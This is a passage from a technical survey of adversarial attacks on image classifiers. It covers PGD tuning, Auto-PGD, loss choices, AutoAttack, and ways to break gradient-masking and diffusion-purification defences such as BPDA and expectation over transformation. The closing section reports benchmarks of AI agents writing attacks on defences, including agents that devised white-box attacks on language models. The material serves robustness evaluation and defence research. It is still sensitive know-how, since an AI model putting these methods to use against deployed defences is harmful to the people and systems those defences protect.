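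Adversarially trained networks are also only approximately linear. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained against a budget of 8/255 was 56.1% accurate under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. An evaluation using only FGSM would have overstated its robustness by at least ten percentage points.

### The attack path as a measure of robustness

If geometry and robustness are closely related, the path of an attack might reveal how robust a network is. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing. He trained three versions of a small convolutional network, one normally, one against attacks with a budget of 0.1, and one against attacks with a budget of 0.2. For each version, he recorded 20-step PGD attacks on 3,000 correctly classified images, with one random start per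 image. He measured robust accuracy separately, with three starts.

| Training | Accuracy with no attack | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

The average loss rose quickly on the ordinary network and slowly on the two robust ones, whose curves were nearly the same and ended at 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule concludes that the loss curve is a poor guide to robustness, because the robust accuracies of these two networks differ by 60 percentage points.

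That comparison mixes two budgets. The loss curves come from attacks at a budget of 0.1, where the networks' robust accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, but the 60-point gap appears at 0.2. Two networks that resist an attack about equally well should have similar loss curves under it. The result does show that loss curves recorded at one budget may not reveal a collapse in robust accuracy at a larger one.

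Durgule's measurements of the gradient's direction are better evidence for his conclusion. At the first step, the cosine similarity between successive gradients averaged 0.76 on the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 on the one trained at 0.2. The gradient therefore turned far more on the second network, although that network was slightly more robust at this budget and much more robust at the larger budget. Durgule suggests that training against the larger budget had flattened the loss around the image. Cosine similarity ignores the gradient's length, so on a nearly flat surface the direction can change a lot while the loss hardly changes.

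The number of steps before the label changed separated the three networks most clearly. The ordinary network usually failed at the first step, failures on the network trained at 0.1 were spread over the run, and many images on the network trained at 0.2 kept their label through all 20 steps. But this measure is close to robust accuracy, which counts those same unchanged images, except any whose label would have changed in attacks from the extra starts. The study used one small architecture and one dataset, so it doesn't show whether a measure of the path alone could predict robustness in larger networks.

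## How many steps, restarts and what step sizes a reliable attack needs

An attacker rarely has to think about step sizes against an ordinarily trained network, because 20 PGD steps make it misclassify almost every image, and the attacker can often try another image if one fails. Measuring the robust accuracy of a defended network is much harder, since every adversarial example the attack misses inflates the measured accuracy.

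An attack that is useful for comparing ordinary networks may be too weak to test adversarially trained ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, found that the AutoAttack set of attacks pushed nearly all networks without adversarial training below 10% accuracy. That left too little difference between them for a comparison, so the study used FGSM and PGD instead. On adversarially trained networks, a weak attack can overstate robust accuracy by several points or by dozens.

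### Step size, step count and budget

Under an L-infinity budget ε, T steps of size α can move a coordinate by at most αT. A coordinate that starts at a random point may have to cross the whole permitted range, from −ε to +ε, so αT should be at least 2ε. *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2024) uses a common CIFAR-10 setting of 20 steps of size 1/255 with a budget of 8/255. Crossing the full range of 16/255 takes 16 of those steps, which leaves only four for changes of direction.

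Suppose an attack can change one coordinate by up to eight brightness levels in either direction, the loss peaks at a change of +3.5, and the random start is −7. The table shows how the change evolves under sign steps of different sizes, measured in brightness levels.

| Step size | Successive positions | Outcome after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −6.75, −6.5, −6.25, … | Reaches −2, still 5.5 short |
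| 2 | −5, −3, −1, 1, 3, 5, 3, 5, … | Alternates between 3 and 5 |
| 16 | 8, −8, 8, −8, … | Bounces between the two edges |
| 16, halved after each move | 8, 0, 4, 2, 3, 3.5 | Reaches the peak on the sixth move |

Large steps do less harm when the loss peaks at the edge of the range, as Moon and colleagues found it does for most coordinates. Even so, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports that a fixed step of 2ε worked significantly worse than smaller steps on most defended models.

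PGD can be weaker than FGSM if its steps are too small, even though it uses more gradients. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) found this with classifiers for cybersecurity data. With ten steps, PGD grew steadily stronger as the step size rose from 0.005 to 0.10, and it matched FGSM only at about 0.05. Ten steps of 0.01, the study's original setting, move an input by at most 0.10, while FGSM with a budget of 0.30 moves it by 0.30 in one step. The paper attributes PGD's weakness partly to the projection, which clips the steps at small budgets, but this is unconvincing because clipping leaves the input at the edge of the budget, where FGSM would have put it.

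### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD (APGD) so that the user chooses only the number of iterations. It starts with large steps that explore the permitted set and shrinks them when progress stalls. A run of 100 iterations under an L-infinity budget works as follows:

1. Set the step size η to 2ε, enough to cross the whole permitted range in one move.
2. Take an ordinary PGD step from the current point x_t to a trial point z.
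3. Blend that step with the previous move, so that the next point is Π(x_t + 0.75(z − x_t) + 0.25(x_t − x_(t−1))). The last term is the momentum, which carries over part of the previous direction.
4. At iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, check progress and halve η if either of two conditions holds. One is that fewer than 75% of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss. The other is that η stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since.
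5. After a halving, go back to the point with the highest loss so far and continue from there.

The first checkpoint falls after 22% of the iterations, and each later interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. If the attack halves the step size at all eight checkpoints, η ends at ε/128, which is a sixteenth of one brightness level for a budget of 8/255.

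Returning to the best point matters because large steps often overshoot. Otherwise, the finer search could start from wherever the attack was at the checkpoint, even if the loss there was low.

To test the schedule, Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations at seven fixed step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100, against adversarially trained networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The loss levelled off after a few iterations except with extremely small steps, which did not reach a better result. Auto-PGD reached a higher loss for every number of iterations they tried, from 25 to 1,000. With more iterations, it explored for longer, so its loss rose more slowly but ended higher.

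Auto-PGD lowered robust accuracy modestly more than the fixed-step version that most often did best. Over 43 defended models, with 100 iterations and five restarts, average robust accuracy was 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under that fixed-step version.

### The choice of loss

In the same comparison, replacing cross-entropy with a different loss lowered the average for that fixed-step attack from 54.84% to 50.42% with the same number of steps. This improvement was about five times as large as the one from the better step schedule.

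The alternatives to cross-entropy use the logits, the raw scores z that a network computes for the labels before converting them to probabilities. The margin loss, also called the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner, is the highest wrong label's logit minus the correct label's. It is positive exactly when the network misclassifies the input. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) divides this margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits.

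Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves all predicted labels unchanged, so it makes the network no harder to fool. The table shows how this scaling changes each loss for a network with three labels, where the first label is correct.

| Loss | Logits 5, 3, 1 | Logits 500, 300, 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.143 | 0 |
| Margin | −2 | −200 |
| DLR | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Cross-entropy fails because its gradient weights each wrong label's logit by that label's probability, and the correct label's logit by its own probability minus one. In 32-bit arithmetic, a gap of 20 between the top two logits is already enough to round the correct label's probability to exactly 1, which removes its term. At gaps above roughly 100, the wrong labels' probabilities also round to zero, so the whole gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow.

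Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence for which almost every coordinate of the gradient was zero. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced the model's accuracy only from 81.30% on clean images to 79.67%, while a targeted version of the DLR loss reduced it to 41.16%. Dividing the logits by a constant before computing cross-entropy also made PGD far more effective.

*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) traces such failures to rounding and to underflow, where a number becomes too small to store. The proposed fix divides the logits by the gap between the top two and multiplies them by a constant chosen to minimise the relative error in the gradient. They report stronger attacks than with the cross-entropy, margin or DLR losses on MNIST and two CIFAR datasets.

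Gradient size causes a different problem when an attack steps along the gradient itself instead of its sign, because it then sets the length of each step. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a defence that its creators mistakenly evaluated this way. At a budget of 0.1, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy loss and over 32% with the margin loss. The cross-entropy gradient varied in size by several orders of magnitude, while the margin gradient rarely varied by more than a factor of ten.

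Losses also differ in which wrong labels they push towards. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* that cross-entropy pushes towards all of them, while the margin loss pushes only towards the one that currently scores highest. Their own loss is the difference between the probabilities of that label and the correct one. Its gradient is a weighted mix of the untargeted and targeted cross-entropy gradients, and they report that an attack using it beat other single attacks on leading robust models.

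An attacker can also try each wrong label in turn. Qin and colleagues call this a multi-targeted attack and count it as successful if any target works. Against one CIFAR-10 defence that Croce and Hein tested, untargeted Auto-PGD with the DLR loss and five restarts reduced accuracy to 48.41%. Nine targeted runs reduced it to 35.93% with less than twice as many steps.

### AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as fooled if any of them succeeds:

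- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, in a single run.
- Auto-PGD with targeted DLR, aimed in turn at the nine wrong labels with the highest scores.
- A targeted version of FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, aimed at the same number of labels.
- Square Attack, a random search that sees only the model's output scores and sends up to 5,000 queries.

The three gradient attacks use 100 iterations per run. The next table gives accuracy after each attack for four of the models that Croce and Hein tested.

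| Model | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarially pretrained | 87.11% | 57.23% | 54.94% | 55.27% | 61.99% | 54.92% |
| CIFAR-10, alternative training loss | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, discontinuous units | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 98.53% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |

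On the first model, targeted DLR accounts for almost all the successful attacks. The other attacks are included because the best single attack varies across the remaining rows, and FAB fails completely on the network with discontinuous units. Square Attack does best on that network because it doesn't use gradients, which are uninformative there (a problem called gradient masking).

AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 models without random components. The difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The networks that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had trained with a curvature penalty kept most of their reported robustness under this much stronger attack, with robust accuracy falling from 36.3% to 33.7% for the ResNet-18 and from 41.4% to 38.5% for the wider network.

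The exception was a model from Qin and colleagues. They had reported 52.81%, and AutoAttack gave 52.84%. They used a variant of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations, or 36,000 steps per image. AutoAttack's gradient attacks take at most 1,900.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes that AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. AutoAttack's fixed settings make results from different papers easier to compare, but they can work poorly on defences unlike those it was designed to test. Croce and Hein recommend it only as a minimal test.

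### What extra steps and restarts achieve

The adversarially pretrained model in the table above comes from *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019). Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika trained it on adversarial versions of downsampled ImageNet images, fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, and measured 57.4% robust accuracy with a 20-step attack. Attacks on the same model by several other researchers show what different uses of computation achieve.

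| Attack | Steps per image, at most | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 20 | 57.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 57.2% |
| PGD, margin loss, 4 starts of 25 steps | 100 | 56.43% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR, 9 targets | 900 | 54.94% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1,000 restarts | 100,000 | 52.9%, on 1,000 images |

Five times as many steps lowered the figure by only 0.2 points. An outside researcher, Marius Mosbach, ran the 1,000 restarts and lowered it to 52.9%, but only on a subset of the test images. With 1,000 images, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so this result does not prove that 1,000 restarts beat AutoAttack's 54.92% on the full test set.

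It would have been easy to mistake the 100-step result for convergence. When more steps stop lowering accuracy, the attack has probably reached the limit of one loss from one starting point. Other losses and starting points may still lower accuracy further.

Restarts raise an attack's success rate slowly because the remaining images differ so much in difficulty. If a random start leads to an adversarial example with probability q, then n starts find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. For an image with q = 10%, ten starts succeed 65% of the time. With q = 0.1%, ten starts succeed 1% of the time, and a thousand starts succeed 63% of the time. The first few restarts therefore break the easier images, and each later gain takes many more runs.

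*MemLoss* (2025) reports that more PGD steps or restarts only slightly lowered an adversarially trained model's accuracy. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a CIFAR-10 network trained on single-step attacks kept 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD but only 42.43% under AutoAttack. Accuracy under PGD can apparently level off about nine points above accuracy under AutoAttack.

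AutoAttack seems to use more steps than necessary. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB and cut the iterations from 100 to 40 to save computation, and its accuracies were only about 0.5 points above the RobustBench figures.

Ranking models by robustness takes less computation than measuring their robustness exactly. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) used ten-step PGD to rank 20 image encoders on a measure derived from the attack. The rankings with one and five restarts had a rank correlation above 0.97, where 1 means the same order. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* also found that restarts did not change which type of network was more vulnerable. Ranking with a weak attack is risky when some of the models have masked gradients, because the wrong model may then come first.

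### AttackBench

Papers that introduce an attack usually report that it beats older ones, though the new attack often gets more passes or better tuning. In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues held every attack to the same limit on passes, in 815 runs on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. They searched for the smallest perturbation budget at which each fixed-budget attack succeeded, so that they could compare it with attacks that have no fixed budget. They scored each attack by how close it came to the smallest perturbations found.

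Under an L-infinity budget on CIFAR-10, targeted Auto-PGD scored 97.6% and the untargeted version 97.5%. Foolbox's version of the basic iterative method, which is essentially PGD without the random start, scored 94.6%. FGSM scored 62.9% but averaged 20 backward passes, compared with 755 for untargeted Auto-PGD. Targeted Auto-PGD also came first on ImageNet, with 99.2%.

Other attacks led under other norms. DDN, which adjusts the perturbation's length separately from its direction, ranked first for L2 on both datasets. No first-place attack used a fixed step size, and nearly all the leading attacks normalised the gradient so that its length did not determine the step size.

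No attack scored 100%, so even the best one missed some smaller perturbations that others found. The benchmark compares attacks only with one another, so there could be even smaller perturbations that none of them found.

Cinà and colleagues also report five programming errors. The original code of one attack crashed unless every image in the batch started out misclassified, and a version of DeepFool in the TorchAttacks library could fail because it looked up a label that did not exist. Differences that don't cause a crash can do more damage because the user gets no warning. For example, many implementations return the last point of a run instead of the best one.

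The ART library's Auto-PGD made five random starts by default, while the original made one. Under an L1 budget, it scored about 26% on CIFAR-10, compared with 90.9% for the original, because the extra restarts used up the passes before the attack could try smaller budgets. Restarts therefore help only if the attacker has enough passes for them in addition to a complete run.

### Better use of the same passes

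Random starts don't use information about the model from earlier runs. In *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) begin each run with a few steps that push the logits in a chosen direction. They choose directions at random in the first round. In later rounds they favour the directions that led to adversarial examples, because they found that these follow a pattern specific to each model.

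Their attack also discards a growing share of the images with the lowest losses at each restart and gives the rest more steps. On nearly 50 defended models, it left robust accuracy 0.1 points lower than AutoAttack did on average, with about a tenth of the forward passes and a fifth of the backward passes. Much of the reduction in forward passes probably comes from leaving out Square Attack's 5,000 queries. Discarding images is useful for measuring accuracy over a whole test set but doesn't help an attacker who needs to fool the model on one particular image.

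Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, keep Auto-PGD's step schedule but change the direction. Instead of the gradient g_t, they follow the sign of

s_t = g_t + β_t s_(t−1),

where β_t depends on how the gradient changed over the last step. The search then moves around more and switches between wrong labels more often. With five restarts each, it beat Auto-PGD on 63 of 64 robust models, and on about three-quarters of them a single run matched or beat Auto-PGD's five. The gains were small, however. On the 17 CIFAR-100 models, the success rate changed by between −0.2 and 1.0 percentage points.

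### Passes per image

The counts for simple attacks follow from their settings. AutoAttack's counts depend on the model, because it stops attacking an image once one of its component attacks succeeds. The averages below, measured on the adversarially pretrained CIFAR-10 model, come from Liu, Cheng and colleagues.

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 20 | 20 |
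| PGD, 100 steps, 10 restarts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| AutoAttack, on an image that resists | at least 6,900 | about 1,900 |
| AutoAttack, measured average | 4,340 | 1,080 |
| Adaptive Auto Attack, measured average | 373 | 183 |

AutoAttack averaged only 310 forward and 230 backward passes on a defence that it broke almost completely. Most of its computation therefore goes into images on which it fails.

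Yamamura and colleagues timed one 100-step run of Auto-PGD on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at 6 minutes 45 seconds on a single RTX 3090 graphics card, or about 0.04 seconds per image. Five restarts took 22 minutes, and at that rate 1,000 would take about three days. Larger networks and datasets take longer, and Xie and colleagues write that AutoAttack often takes longer than training the model. They built their faster attack partly to evaluate ImageNet models on a million images, and found that robustness on those images differed significantly from robustness on the usual test set.

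### Signs that a run has not converged

The easiest check is the loss curve. If the average loss is still rising at the last step, the attack needs more or larger steps. Durgule set the step size to a quarter of the budget and found the loss levelled off before the twentieth step. A loss that jumps up and down without rising overall suggests the steps are too large.

Whatever the curve looks like, an attack may be faulty if PGD fools fewer images than FGSM under the same budget, or if a larger budget lowers the success rate. With no limit on the perturbation, an attack should succeed on every image, because it could replace the picture with one from another class. Cinà and colleagues used this to test for faulty attacks, and one implementation fooled CIFAR-10 models on only 42.9% of images.

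Changing one setting at a time can expose less obvious failures. If doubling the steps, adding restarts or halving the step size noticeably lowers robust accuracy, the earlier figure was too high. A large gap between results with the cross-entropy and DLR losses, or many gradient entries that are exactly zero, indicates a problem with the loss that extra steps won't fix. Croce and Hein also found that a fixed step of 2ε tended to work best on models with masked gradients, where PGD behaves more like random search than gradient ascent.

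## Defences that hide or roughen the gradient

PGD works only if the gradient points towards higher loss. A defender can try to make the gradient zero, random or erratic while the model still classifies clean images correctly. Researchers call it gradient masking when the gradient becomes uninformative but the adversarial examples remain. The attacker then has to find a direction that increases the loss some other way, and the value of the defence depends on how much effort that takes.

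In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. The defences' creators claimed robustness to white-box attackers but offered no proofs. Seven defences relied on "obfuscated gradients", the paper's term for gradient masking that results from a defence's design. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, within the perturbation budgets the creators chose. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, and their reported accuracies held up.

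The paper distinguishes three kinds of obfuscated gradient:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defence includes an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding.
- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next because the defence draws random numbers.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients become too small or too large to use, typically in very long computations.

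The table gives four of the broken defences, with the accuracy their creators reported under attack and the accuracy under the new attacks.

| Defence | Main obstacle | Reported | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Rebuilding the image, for example from patches of clean images | Shattered and stochastic | over 60% | 0% |
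| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to replace the image with a more probable one nearby | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |

Masking can also undermine a defence that works. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%, but the new attack lowered this to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept about 50% at the same budget. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the network never learned to resist a strong one.

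In the original evaluation of that combined defence, adversarial examples made on a different model lowered accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack lowered it only to 80%. This was a warning sign, because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a worse result means that her gradients are unreliable. Athalye and colleagues also count it as a warning sign when random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.

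### A stand-in for the missing derivative

Suppose a defence rounds an input x to the nearest tenth before passing it to the network, and the network's score is 0.58 minus the rounded value. The network makes an error when the score falls below zero. At x = 0.52, the rounded value is 0.5 and the score is 0.08. A small change in x leaves the rounded value the same, so the true derivative is zero and gives PGD no direction in which to change x.

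Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the defence unmodified on the forward pass and replaces the operation that blocks the gradient with a differentiable one on the backward pass. Rounding changes its input only slightly, so the attacker can treat it as a function that returns its input unchanged and has a derivative of 1. The estimated derivative of the score is then −1, so she raises x in steps of 0.01. The first two steps don't change the score, but the third takes x to 0.55, which rounds up to 0.6, and the score drops to −0.02.

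Each BPDA step takes no more passes than an ordinary one when the stand-in is this simple, but the attack may need more steps because each gradient is slightly wrong. The attacker has to keep the real operation on the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used a stand-in on both passes, the attack became many times less effective or failed completely, because it was optimising against a model without the defence.

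BPDA still works on recent systems. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents that read web-shop pages. With the images compressed as JPEGs, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who didn't know about the compression and 8.3% against one who did and used BPDA. The samples were small, but the 95% intervals for the two figures are far apart.

### Averaging over random draws

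If a defence transforms its input at random, a gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next. The attacker wants to raise the average loss over all draws. Because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, she computes the gradient for n random draws at each step and follows the mean. This is called expectation over transformation (EOT), and each step takes n times as much computation.

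"Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization", which proposed random resizing and padding as a defence, dismissed a similar attack as "computationally impossible". The defence had 32 possible sizes and many padding positions, or 12,528 patterns in total, but an attacker needs to try only a sample of them.

The number of random draws an attacker must average depends on how noisy the gradient is. Suppose the derivative for one pixel averages 0.1 but varies between draws with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the variation is roughly normal, a single draw gives the correct sign 63% of the time, the mean of ten draws 85%, and the mean of 40 draws 98%. If the standard deviation tripled, the attacker would need nine times as many draws for the same reliability. A defender can therefore add noise to force the attacker to do more computation, but noise also reduces accuracy on clean images.

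Stochastic activation pruning switches off neurons at random. Athalye and colleagues broke it with gradients from just ten random draws per step. At a perturbation budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), they reduced the network's accuracy to zero. Accuracy was still below 10% when they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

### Smoothing a rough surface

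Averaging over the defence's randomness gives a better gradient at one point, but that gradient may still be a poor guide to the loss a short distance away. For example, let the loss along some direction be

x + 0.1 sin(100x).

The ripple never changes the loss by more than 0.1, yet the slope swings between −9 and 11 and has the wrong sign at 47% of positions. An attacker can average the slope over nearby points, chosen with normally distributed offsets of standard deviation 0.03. The exact average stays between 0.89 and 1.11, so it always has the right sign. An estimate from 100 random points would have the right sign about 92% of the time.

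Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, added smoothing of the loss to PGD. At each step, their attack samples m points around the current image and follows the average of their gradients. If the defence is randomised, the attack also averages over n draws of the defence's randomness at each point, so each step requires mn gradients.

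The tests covered four defences that add random noise inside the network (PNI, L2P, SE-SNN and WCA) and two with no randomness (k-WTA and Anti-Adversaries). k-WTA replaces ReLU with a discontinuous function, and Anti-Adversaries adds a layer in front of the network that makes the loss discontinuous. The table gives robust accuracy under 100 steps of each attack, on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a set of higher-resolution photographs.

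| Defence | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, smoothed PGD | Imagenette, PGD | Imagenette, smoothed PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNI | 31.4% | 13.7% | 42.3% | 24.3% |
| L2P | 20.5% | 18.2% | 42.4% | 23.2% |
| SE-SNN | 13.9% | 12.5% | 41.1% | 21.7% |
| WCA | 58.6% | 37.6% | 50.3% | 35.6% |
| Anti-Adversaries | 43.6% | 25.9% | 57.1% | 39.4% |
| k-WTA | 48.2% | 30.7% | 52.0% | 28.3% |

The last two rows are the clearest evidence that smoothing helps the attack, because those defences have no randomness to average out. But the smoothed attack computes m times as many gradients per step, so some of its advantage could come from the extra computation. Ten smoothed steps beat 100 ordinary ones on two of the six CIFAR-10 defences and four of the six Imagenette defences.

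All six defences kept some accuracy under attack, but this accuracy is only an upper bound on their robustness. A gradient-free attack might lower it further, as Square Attack did for another network with discontinuous units.

Eustratiadis and colleagues also prove a bound on the error in their estimate of the smoothed loss. The bound is pessimistic, but keeping it constant as images get larger only requires m to grow in proportion to the number of input values, not exponentially.

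### Diffusion purification

A purifier is meant to remove the perturbation before the classifier sees the image. DiffPure, published in 2022, adds enough random noise to drown out the perturbation, then restores the image with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in many small steps. The defence is random and takes up to 100 steps, so it combines two of the obstacles from 2018.

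*DiffAttack* (2023) reports that AutoAttack fails against diffusion-based purification because of vanishing or exploding gradients, randomness, and the memory needed for the backward pass. DiffPure uses the adjoint method, which saves memory by reconstructing the intermediate images numerically instead of storing them. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questions this choice because the method depends on the accuracy of the numerical solver.

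Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, computed the full gradient instead. They used checkpointing to fit it into memory, storing only the image after each denoising step. The table compares attacks on DiffPure for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.40% |
| Adjoint method, from DiffPure's creators | 71.29% |
| Best earlier attack, from 2023 | 51.13% |
| Full gradient, 200 steps, 20 draws | 45.83% |
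| Full gradient, 200 steps, 40 draws | 45.64% |
| Full gradient, 400 steps, 20 draws | 46.16% |

Doubling the draws or the steps made no real difference, so the attack could make use of only about 4,000 gradients per image. DiffPure was still about as accurate under this attack as the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained adversarially. Unlike most of the 2018 defences, it seems to provide some real robustness as well as gradient masking, although a better attack could lower its accuracy again.

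In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) found a similar robust accuracy for DiffPure, 42.75% on a different sample of about 500 images. They also attacked a purifier that takes 1,500 small random steps guided by an energy-based model, which scores how natural an image looks. Its creators had reported 54.9% robust accuracy under BPDA. With full gradients, accuracy fell to 6.08%, though on a version that Du and colleagues had retrained with smoother activation functions. An ordinary backward pass ran out of memory after 150 of the 1,500 steps. Checkpointing kept memory use constant but roughly doubled the time.

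Randomness can also make an attack look stronger than it is. If a purifier sometimes causes an error by chance, an attacker who stops at the first error will count some failed attacks as successes. *DiffAttack* reported an accuracy of 46.88% for DiffPure. When Du and colleagues reran that attack and averaged the predictions over 50 purifications of each attacked image, accuracy was 61.57%.

Defenders have responded with better purifiers that don't rely on the gradient taking too much compute to calculate. Li and colleagues trained a diffusion model specifically to turn noisy adversarial images back into clean ones. Under their own full-gradient attack, it beat DiffPure by an average of 4.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10, with similar accuracy on clean images. *NADD* (2026) introduced a purifier with only 38 steps, few enough for the researchers to compute full gradients when testing it.

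Long purification may not provide much robustness. When Li and colleagues ran DiffPure with a denoising method that adds no new randomness, its robust accuracy was 41.21% with 100 denoising steps and 41.41% with one. Accuracy on clean images fell from 93.50% to 91.80%. The defender could therefore avoid nearly all the computation with little loss of accuracy, but this would reduce the attacker's computation by as much.

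### The bill for each side

We can compare the defender's and attacker's compute by counting a forward pass through the classifier as one unit and assuming that a backward pass or a single denoising step also takes one unit. Without a defence, classifying an image takes 1 unit and a 100-step attack takes 200.

Now add a purifier with 100 denoising steps. Classifying an image costs 101 units. The attack costs 101 times as much as before because of the longer computation, 20 times more because it averages over 20 draws, and twice as much again because of checkpointing. The total is

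200 × 101 × 20 × 2 = 808,000 units.

The attack now takes 4,040 times as much computation, but the defender's own computation has also grown by a factor of 101. Doubling the length of the purifier would roughly double the computation for both. The remaining factor of 40 applies only to the attacker, and it doesn't change with the length of the purifier or the size of the image.

The defender also has to purify every image, attacked or not. A service that classifies a million images a day would use an extra 100 million units of computation daily, more than the 80.8 million needed to attack 100 images. A defender also has good reason to average over many purifications, because Du and colleagues found that averaging 50 raised DiffPure's accuracy on clean images from 89.0% to 93.3%. Each classification would then take 5,050 units, so the attack would take 160 times as much computation as a classification,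 compared with 200 times when there was no defence.

Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than an otherwise equal one that takes one second. This is sensible when measuring robustness, since an evaluation should not stop because the attack is slow, but a large constant-factor slowdown can still matter in practice. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attack on 64 images protected by a purifier with only nine steps, which took two A100 graphics cards two days, or 1.5 card-hours per image. That much computation would deter someone from attacking a million images, but not from attacking one.

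### Expert labour

An attacker can't run any of this computation until someone has chosen a stand-in, found the source of randomness or worked out how to fit the gradient into memory. An attack designed for a particular defence, with full knowledge of how it works, is called an adaptive attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that the best attacks on ciphers and computer systems usually come from human ingenuity, whereas algorithms that need little computation, such as PGD, break image defences better than people can. Masking makes some ingenuity necessary again, because PGD fails until an expert has repaired the gradient.

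*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of this work language models can do. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An AI agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images and has to write an attack. The attack succeeds if the defence's accuracy falls below half its accuracy on clean images.

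An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real defences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. The attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model, and the whole benchmark took 24 to 56 hours on a machine with one graphics card.

The agents worked in four stages, and the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet show where it failed.

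| Stage | Real defences that passed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image and get its output | 31 |
| Make the computation differentiable | 22 |
| Attack with one gradient step | 13 |
| Attack with many steps | 11 |

Half of the 40 failures came before the agent had computed any gradient. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow software library, mainly because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have. The benchmark therefore measures skill with untidy code as much as skill at repairing gradients. Carlini and colleagues also struggled with this code. They started with 211 papers that had published their code, and couldn't get most of the defences to run after a few hours of manual work.

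The conference version of the paper (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), published later that year, reported better results. Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences, and the strongest combination of agents broke 87% and 37%. These figures probably understate what agents can do in 2026. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents experimenting without human help devised white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. But those agents started with working attack code and a script that scored each attempt, so they skipped the stage where most of the earlier failures occurred.

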